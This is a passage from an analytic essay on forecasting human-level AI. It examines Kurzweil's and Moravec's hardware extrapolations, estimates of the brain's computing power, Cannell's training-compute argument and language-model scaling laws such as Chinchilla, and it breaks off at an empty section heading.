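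Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves tried to do that in 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that the software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. They expected the scientific understanding to come too slowly for human-level AI by 2045. In a passage reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. If so, knowledge of the brain doesn't grow the way knowledge of computers does in Kurzweil's equations.

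In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in his own 2005 book. He also said he had been hearing the criticism that software is not improving since 1999. As a counterexample, he cited a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is good evidence that software can improve quickly, at least on a well-defined problem. It also suggests that transistor counts are a poor proxy, because tracking hardware alone would have missed most of the improvement.

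The dispute is about how fast the relevant understanding grows. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil holds that it grows exponentially and will be sufficient by the time the hardware is ready. AI Impacts objects that his argument shows software developing "fast" in some sense, but he never gives the speed in years, so the argument can't show that the software will be ready in time.

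Neither Kurzweil nor Allen and Greaves foresaw how AI would develop. Today's leading systems came mostly from training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without brain scans or a detailed theory of cognition. This weakens the complexity brake argument, because developers made substantial progress without the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought they needed. Kurzweil was right to expect rapid progress in software but wrong about its main source.

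The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a different objection in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, that the problems processors have to solve grow impressively too. If a program needs n² steps to handle n items, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about 32 times as many items in the same time. If the program needs 2ⁿ steps, the faster computer can handle only about ten more items. In that case, exponential growth in hardware would bring slow, steady gains in the size of problem it can solve.

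Kurzweil answered in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the brain thinks in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. He concluded that some method must avoid Lanier's difficulty, and that researchers could find it by studying the brain. The brain does show that such a method exists, but Allen and Kurzweil were arguing about how long it takes to find one.

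### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

Kurzweil sometimes went beyond the claim that machines would reach a threshold. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that by the end of the 21st century nonbiological intelligence would be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence". This claim requires a ratio scale of intelligence, and the only one in the essay is computing speed.

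Thorstad criticizes this kind of reasoning with an example in which computers become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. Transistor counts doubled about 25 times in that period. If each doubling adds a fixed amount of intelligence, just as it adds a roughly fixed amount to chess ratings, intelligence rose by 25 equal steps instead. The transistor counts are the same either way, so they can't show which description is right.

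Thorstad asks defenders of the larger figure both to define intelligence in a way that makes the figure true and to show that intelligence in that sense would have the effects they forecast. For example, they have to explain why a machine with twice as much of it would be twice as good at designing AI, and why one with a thousand times as much as a person would have enormous power. Computers had already improved 33 millionfold on such a scale by 2022 without taking over the world, so another thousandfold increase need not be alarming.

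Critics might object that chess ratings and similar measures are poor guides to intelligence. Thorstad invites them to produce a better measure that grows exponentially, and argues that nobody had produced a plausible one. Researchers have since proposed the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, though this measures performance, and much of its growth comes from better software.

Thorstad's objection has less force against threshold forecasts, which don't require intelligence to be proportional to computing power. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI could be right even if his "trillions of trillions" is meaningless as a measure of intelligence.

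### How Kurzweil's predictions did

Armstrong and colleagues examined Kurzweil's argument and his record in their 2014 assessment. They propose testing trends without a known cause for "counterfactual resiliency", which means asking whether the trend would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is almost certainly wrong when applied to the whole history of life and technology. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution. The narrower claim about computing is much more plausible. Armstrong and colleagues find it hard to imagine a technological civilisation lasting through the past fifty years without exponential growth in computing, though they allow that this growth may need a free market,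 since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

The test depends on what the person applying it can imagine, and a trend that passes it can still run into physical limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also cites an economic study that found research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more on research.

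The same test applies to the mapping from hardware to intelligence. If researchers had discovered today's methods for training neural networks ten years earlier or later, while chips developed exactly as they did, the chips of 2020 would have run much better or much worse AI. The assumption that each transistor count corresponds to a fixed level of intelligence therefore fails the test that the growth of computing passes.

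Armstrong and colleagues also checked the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split the predictions into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. The volunteers made 531 assessments and counted a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011.

| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
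| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

In an assessment by Armstrong and colleagues, about 42% of Kurzweil's predictions were rated true or weakly true. A separate group of online volunteers was harsher, rating 57% false or weakly false in a less rigorous exercise. In studies that Kurzweil commissioned, 102 of 108 predictions and 127 of 147 were judged correct. Armstrong and colleagues find 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but they take the gap between his scores and theirs as a sign that he does not learn well from feedback. They advise readers to trust his model of exponential trends more than his personal judgement.

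Even their qualified praise for the model is slightly stronger than the score supports. The same volunteers didn't grade a forecaster who ignored exponential trends, so we can't tell how much the trends helped. Many correct predictions about computers might have come from an inventor's knowledge of products already in development.

The score is even weaker evidence about how computing power maps to intelligence. In the book, Kurzweil did not expect machines to pass the Turing test routinely, by conversing well enough for people to take them for human, until 2029. His predictions for 2009 were about things like portable computers, speech recognition and the spare capacity of the internet, so he could have got all 172 right and still been wrong about what a machine with the brain's processing power can do.

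### Predicting insight

Moore's figures show that steady work, which Armstrong and colleagues call "grind", is hard to separate from insight. Clever design was the largest factor in the early growth of component counts, yet the combined ideas of many engineers produced a smooth curve. Insight can be predictable when a field needs many small ideas and can tolerate a delay in any one of them, but it is much harder to predict when progress depends on one large idea.

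Armstrong and colleagues use the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as their example of insight. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

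Forecasters were badly wrong about when the Riemann Hypothesis would be proved. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s in July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Armstrong and colleagues were right that such a result is hard to date. Extrapolating from hardware growth would not have helped much, because even if training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have less than doubled between July and the proof.

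The proof also makes it seem less likely that only people can supply insight. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Alpöge supplied some of the starting ideas, but he said that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. If developers can get new ideas by running AI systems for longer, they can do some work by paying for more computation instead of waiting for a person to have an insight. This would support Kurzweil's case, because AI systems could then supply ideas for better AI software.

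Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, since a program such as Lean can check whether a proof is right. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Researchers who want to improve general intelligence have no equivalent way to check whether a new idea has worked.

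## Processing power compared with brains

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's processing power to predict when hardware would match it. The best-known estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started with the eye.

### Moravec's estimate

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step of a program. The estimate takes five steps:

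1. The retina reports to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
2. It sends about ten such sets of reports a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions per second, which is 10⁹, or 1,000 MIPS.
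5. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction. If Kasparov used only one part in 3,000, the same match would imply a brain 100 times as powerful as Moravec estimated.

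The fifth step is also open to dispute. In comments published with the essay, the researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons (nerve cells) as the retina. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would make Moravec's estimate 10 to 100 times smaller. Moravec replied that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one large one, so he expected computing power to follow volume. He agreed that the retina is unusual, since it has to be thin and transparent, but he couldn't say whether this made his estimate too high or too low.

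### Whether he forecast hardware or intelligence

Moravec's prediction that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second) before 2030 has held up well. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), an investigation for Open Philanthropy, lists a chip costing about $10,000 that performs roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Graphics cards for home computers have since reached similar speeds in low-precision arithmetic. The comparison is loose because a FLOP and an instruction are different units.

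Readers disagree about whether Moravec was also predicting human-level AI for the 2020s. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, credits him with forecasting AGI for around 2028. Parts of the 1998 essay and the exchange printed with it support that reading. Moravec wrote that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware, and he told the economist Robin Hanson that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". In a simplified model he gave Hanson, researchers achieve full AI in the year their computers reach 100 million MIPS.

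In other passages, Moravec put human-level AI later. He compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He wrote that at the then-current rate, the flood would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. He also expected robots to need about four decades of development, and to have roughly the motor skills of a lizard by 2010. Most of these predictions fit a forecast of cheap hardware in the 2020s and machines that match people at everything a couple of decades later.

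Hanson questioned the link between hardware and progress in AI. Moravec's examples included chess, vision and speech recognition, and Hanson said that many AI researchers had avoided such fields because a lack of computing power seemed to limit progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would not have helped them much. Moravec answered that they had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought. The success of language models supports Moravec on this point, although it required new training methods as well as hardware.

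### Why the estimates differ

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals between neurons instead of copying a function. Neurons send one another electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. Bostrom's sum was

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal

This comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded down to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, and he used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower end of his range. Carlsmith collects many other estimates, including two of Kurzweil's.

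| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Instructions that match the retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Bits in the signals that cross synapses | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 200 calculations a second at each of 10¹⁴ connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (upper figure) | 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse | 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | FLOP/s that would plausibly be enough to match the brain's performance | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

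Two of Bostrom's choices account for much of the gap between his estimate and Moravec's. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse, whereas Carlsmith's 2020 summary of his findings, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, puts the average firing rate of a neuron at 0.1 to 1 spike a second. Bostrom also counted each bit as an operation. With one signal a second and one operation per signal, Bostrom's estimate falls to 5 × 10¹⁴, only five times Moravec's.

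Estimates of the brain's computing power depend even more on the level of detail modelled. A 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, which Carlsmith reviews, gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons and 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Nobody knows how much of this detail thinking depends on. Even for the retina, estimates depend on which functions are included. Besides detecting edges and movement, it anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. According to Carlsmith, neural networks that predict its output more fully use around 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina.

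One uncertainty is how much computation happens in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its signals. In the simpler of two basic models Carlsmith compares, a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one function to the total, which takes 1,010 FLOP. In the other, ten branches each process 100 inputs before the cell combines the results, which takes 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. But Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the behaviour of a detailed model of a single neuron. Running one such network for each neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

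Carlsmith treats that result as weak evidence for a high figure. A smaller network might work as well, and a system such as a hurricane can take a supercomputer to predict without being able to do the supercomputer's work.

These estimates also address different questions. Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, and he doesn't treat FLOP/s as a measure of intelligence. He compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough for a new one. The count doesn't show the smallest number that would do, and if the old bridge is steel, there may be no single number of bricks "equivalent" to it. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

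Agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks, because many of them use the same method, multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates, and would share any error in it.

Bostrom's hardware forecast was accurate. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the first mark by 2005, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had passed the second by 2020. But reaching the lower threshold did not by itself produce the software for general AI. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability below 50%.

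### Equal speeds and unequal abilities

Suppose two machines each perform 10¹¹ operations per second. The first has a hundred processors that each take a billion steps a second, and the second has a billion processors that each take a hundred steps a second. If a calculation has a billion steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the first machine finishes in one second. The second takes almost four months, because the steps can't be divided among its processors to run at the same time.

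The brain is more like the second machine. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) cites neuroscience's "hundred-step rule": neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. A machine with a few fast processors is less limited, because it can do in sequence the work that many slow processors would do in parallel, as long as it has enough memory.

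Operations also differ in precision. Bostrom notes that large pools of neurons often have to fire together, or background noise would drown their signal. If a thousand neurons fire to send one message, counting spikes gives a thousand operations where a computer might need one. Computer arithmetic is exact enough to carry out billions of steps in a row without losing the result. Moravec put a person's speed at general-purpose calculation below one instruction per second, although he rated the same person's brain at 10¹⁴. The larger number describes how well the brain does things like seeing, and is a poor guide to how fast a person can do long division.

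Fast processors are little use if data reaches them slowly. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. Communication delays kept the program below about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation already reached 20. Limited memory can also be an obstacle. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program had to rebuild the simulated anatomy at every time step.

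Estimates of the brain's computing power based on communication also differ widely. AI Impacts estimated how much traffic the brain's connections carry and assumed that the brain has the same ratio of calculation to communication as a supercomputer, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead compared the brain's communication with that of one Nvidia chip, which Carlsmith says would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

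Processing speed also leaves out the computation needed for learning. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. A computer fast enough to run a brain-like system might therefore be far too slow to train one in a reasonable time. This is why Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used brain estimates as one input to a forecast based on training compute. Yudkowsky later criticised this method.

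Even a very small nervous system can be hard to reproduce. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computers were easily fast enough to simulate 302 neurons, but researchers didn't know what each neuron does with its inputs.

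### What brain size predicts

Biologists are better placed than AI forecasters to test a proxy for intelligence, because they can weigh a brain or count its neurons and test the animal's behaviour separately.

In people, brain size is weakly linked to test scores. A 2022 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues covered 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants. Most reasonable ways of combining the results gave a correlation between brain volume and IQ in the mid-0.20s, and selective reporting had probably inflated it a little. A correlation of 0.25 means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is larger than about 84% of other people's would, on average, score only about four IQ points above the mean.

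Some of the correlation between brain size and intelligence may not be due to size. Yudkowsky, who uses a correlation of about 0.3, notes that childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites could affect both brain growth and test scores. He also points out that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average scientist, though his brain was nowhere near twice as large.

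Differences between species are much larger. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues reported tests of self-control on 567 animals from 36 species. In one test an animal had to reach food through the open end of a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing straight at it. Across species, absolute brain volume predicted success best. In 2016 Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave a latched box of food to 140 zoo animals from 39 species of carnivore, and 49 of the animals opened it. Species with larger brains for their body size did better. Both studies suggest that brain size matters, but the two measures can rank the same species differently, because a bear has a larger brain than a fox but not necessarily a larger one for its body size.

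Members of the crow family perform better than their absolute brain size would predict. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder test to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, and found that they did as well as great apes, even though a chimpanzee's brain weighs more than twenty times as much as a raven's. Birds pack their neurons tightly, and a raven has about two billion, more than a cat, whose brain is larger. Comparing neuron counts instead of brain size therefore narrows the gap between ravens and apes, but apes still have many more neurons.

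An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. In the cerebral cortex alone, the elephant has 5.6 billion and a person about 16 billion, but long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion. Bostrom suggests that whales might lack human language and abstract thought because of a simple difference, such as a weaker drive to learn abstract relationships. If so, size alone does not explain the ranking. Moving from brain weight to neurons to cortical neurons until people come first also risks circularity, because the measure is then chosen to produce the expected ranking.

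Some impressive behaviour needs little hardware. A bee has roughly a million neurons, yet in 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to move a small ball to a target for sugar water. Bees that had watched another bee fetch the farthest of three balls often used a nearer one instead, so they had not simply copied what they saw. This one skill doesn't make bees generally intelligent, but anyone who had estimated the brain size it requires from its resemblance to tool use would probably have guessed far too high.

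Moravec defended the importance of scale by asking whether a mouse, whose brain is about a thousand times smaller than ours, could achieve human intelligence. Few people would say yes, and size is probably a real limit over so large a range. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees' brains, but Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference in ability must come from better algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough, our ancestors would probably have evolved human intelligence much sooner.

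Yudkowsky adds that better algorithms change how useful a given amount of hardware is. Brains kept growing during human evolution, which suggests that each improvement in their algorithms made extra brain tissue more useful. He concludes that there is "no calculable constant threshold to be crossed", and that plotting Moore's law to date the arrival of AI is pointless. His evidence counts strongly against a fixed threshold, but a looser forecast could still allow the threshold to fall as software improves.

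### Cannell's argument from lifetime training

In 2022 Cannell proposed measuring a system by its total training compute, which is its computing speed multiplied by the time it spends learning. He argued that the intelligence of the best brains and neural networks is roughly proportional to this total. He estimated 10¹⁷ operations for a honey bee, based on a billion synapses, 100 operations a second at each, and a million seconds to maturity, and about 10²⁵ for a person at the age of 30. He put GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, at 3 × 10²³, between a raven and a person, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

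The idea has real advantages over Moravec's. It accounts for the fact that a brain has to learn before it can perform, and it covers animals and machines with one quantity. Its main evidence is that total training compute puts a varied list of brains and networks in what Cannell considers the right order. The six whole brains on the list are these, with rounded neuron counts added:

| Animal | Neurons | Learning time (seconds) | Training compute (operations) |
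|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 10⁵ | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 1 million | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10 million | 10⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
| Cat | 1.2 billion | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 10⁸ | 2 × 10²² |
| Human | 86 billion | 10⁹ | 10²⁵ |

The columns for neuron count, learning time and training compute all rank the six animals in the same order, even though learning time ignores brain size. These animals therefore can't show that training compute is the better measure. A useful test would need cases where the measures give different rankings, such as an animal with few neurons and a long childhood.

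The intelligence ranking was not independent either. Cannell imagined a committee of experts scoring each brain, but he ranked the six animals himself and called the order obvious. A person is obviously more intelligent than a worm, but it is less clear that a lizard is more intelligent than a bee, and people who rank animals by intuition may well be influenced by brain size. He also chose the systems himself, in a way he called "semi-random", and included only successful ones.

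Comparisons between animals and machines depend even more on judgement. One critic thought Gato, a DeepMind system trained on hundreds of tasks, was much less capable than a raven and less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell ranked it closer to a raven. He placed VPT, an OpenAI system that plays Minecraft, between a cat and a raven, though by his own figures it had more training compute than either. The mismatch is within the tenfold error he allowed, but it shows that his ranking is less exact than a sorted table makes it look. He also wrote that VPT played as well as expert humans, but withdrew the claim when another critic objected.

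Cannell's formula also makes intelligence proportional to training compute, so a person would be 100 million times as intelligent as a bee. Like the 33-million-fold figure for transistors, this multiple is meaningful only if intelligence can be measured on a ratio scale, and the list could support a ranking at most.

Cannell's conditions also make the rule hard to refute. It applies only to learning systems that are "sufficiently flexible and efficient". Some such condition is necessary, since his own table includes the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, thousands of times his figure for a person, and learned nothing. But if a network uses a lot of compute and performs poorly, a defender can call it inefficient and exclude it. Cannell also predicted that many models would exceed the brain's training compute without being AGI, because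 they would lack the right design or training. To test the rule fairly, researchers would have to choose which systems qualify before seeing how they perform, then have judges who don't know the compute figures rank the systems' behaviour.

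## Training compute and model performance

Language models allow a fairer test of training compute than Cannell's list of animals and machines. A developer can train a series of models with the same design on the same kind of text, vary only their size and the length of training, and measure how well each one predicts text that was not in its training data. The regularities researchers found this way are the best evidence for using computing power as a proxy for intelligence.

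### Counting the operations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, set out the usual way to count its training compute. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes six:

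training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 174.6 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports the same figure. The rule leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which are usually less than 10% of the total, according to the paper.

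The rule still describes pre-training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It fits post-training less well, when developers teach the model to follow instructions or solve problems, because much of the computation can go into generating the model's own attempts.

### A formula for prediction error

In 2022 most developers were making their models larger while training them all on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether this was a good use of compute. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

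L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error based on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The term with N is the extra error from a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is that from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these errors shrink as N and D grow.

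The published values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The published values implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods pointed to about 20. The corrected formula agrees with the lower figure:

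L = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

The next table applies it to three models. DeepMind developed Gopher and Chinchilla. MMLU is a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Error from size | Error from data | Predicted loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 | 43.9% |
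| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 | 67.6% |

Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their analysis. They gave it roughly Gopher's compute but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. Compute therefore sets the lowest error a developer can reach with a given method, and a developer who divides that compute poorly between model size and training data ends up with a higher error.

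The predicted loss in the GPT-3 row is approximate, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained on DeepMind's text. Still, GPT-3 and Gopher have MMLU scores 16 points apart even though their predicted losses are almost the same. A forecaster who knew only the predicted loss would have missed most of that difference.

The returns to compute look small when measured in loss. If a developer splits compute well between model size and training data, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. A hundred times Chinchilla's compute would lower its predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.89, which would raise the typical probability it gives to the right token from about 14% to 15%.

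The figure of "a third of the avoidable error" depends on an estimate of E, because avoidable error is the loss above E and nobody can observe E directly. The original fit put E at 1.69, which left Chinchilla with 0.23 of avoidable error, while the corrected fit leaves it with 0.16.

### How the laws stand now

Later researchers have kept the general pattern and revised the details. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

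The 2022 formula also treats the effects of model size and data on the loss as separate. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, find that this makes the formula inaccurate for models trained on very little or very much text for their size. Letting size and data interact cut the error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

Extrapolation can be very accurate when the fitted equation has the right form. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of compute and model size, then predicted the loss of five larger models trained afterwards. The largest used 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. Every prediction was within 1% of the actual loss, though all the models shared a design and a dataset.

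### From prediction error to tasks

Users want a model that solves their problems, and the link between loss and solved problems is less regular. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of these problems. At 90% it solves 12%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore leave the share of problems solved nearly flat for a long time before it rises sharply.

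Forecasters often predict accuracy from compute in two stages, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe. Forecasters first predict loss from compute, then fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. But if all the small models score near zero, forecasters can't tell from the data where the curve will start to rise.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed accuracy improving smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, accuracy jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse, or followed no clear trend. They counted a task as predictable if a straight line closely fit the relation between accuracy and a transformed version of the loss. A task with a sudden jump fails that standard even though more compute helps, so 39% is not the share of tasks on which compute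 matters.

Their results also show how much the mapping depends on choices unrelated to compute. To compare models trained on different text, researchers must choose a common text on which to measure loss. For one set of reading questions, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than models trained on C4 when the common text was web pages, but worse when it was computer code. On a test of common sense, accuracy rose and fell irregularly in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's.

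Changes in training data account for much of the difficulty in predicting performance from compute. A review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reports evidence that loss tracks ability across changes in model size, design and training settings as long as the pre-training data stay fixed. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same compute on different data can differ in task performance. Outside forecasters comparing companies over ten years can't hold the data fixed the way a company can when it plans its next model.

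Forecasts of task scores have improved since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extend the accuracy curves of other models. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted S-curves.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way round the problem of small models that score zero. They made each test easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence each word of its answer. With enough help even small models scored above zero, and the researchers fitted one curve to compute and help together. They then set the help to zero to predict scores on the original test.

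For a series of models called Delphi, researchers used training runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP to predict how a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would score on a set of school-level maths problems. The larger model scored 25.9%. The new method's prediction was within 3 percentage points of that score, while a standard scaling law missed by 13. Across several model families and three tests, the new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

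In the same experiment, larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones at every level of help. A given amount of help had the same effect as a roughly fixed number of tenfold increases in compute, wherever the researchers checked. Conjoint measurement tests for this kind of trade-off between two quantities. Where the trade-off holds, the logarithm of compute can serve as an interval scale of ability on that test, for models trained in that way. The pattern was cleaner for some models than for others, and it doesn't show whether two different tests would give the same scale.

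### Steady gains from exponential growth

Ability often grows with the logarithm of computing power, so equal gains require equal multiples of computing power. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point on the CITP Blog using the nearly straight-line rise in computer chess ratings. He noted that chess algorithms had also improved exponentially, so hardware alone doesn't explain the rise. Thorstad cites results from other fields that follow a similar pattern.

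Felten argued against the idea that intelligent machines would design better machines in an accelerating loop. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, and its intelligence grows over time T like T × log T, only slightly faster than linearly. He found this plausible but did not claim to know it. A critic could accept the chess data and still doubt that designing AI follows the same curve.

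Because returns are logarithmic, forecasts also depend on how long spending can keep growing. According to *Trends in AI*, a page the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, that growth has produced four equal gains. At the same rate, the next tenfold increase would take about 17 months. But training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49% a year. If companies stopped raising their budgets and relied on better chips alone, a tenfold increase would take almost six years.

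### Models that break the ranking

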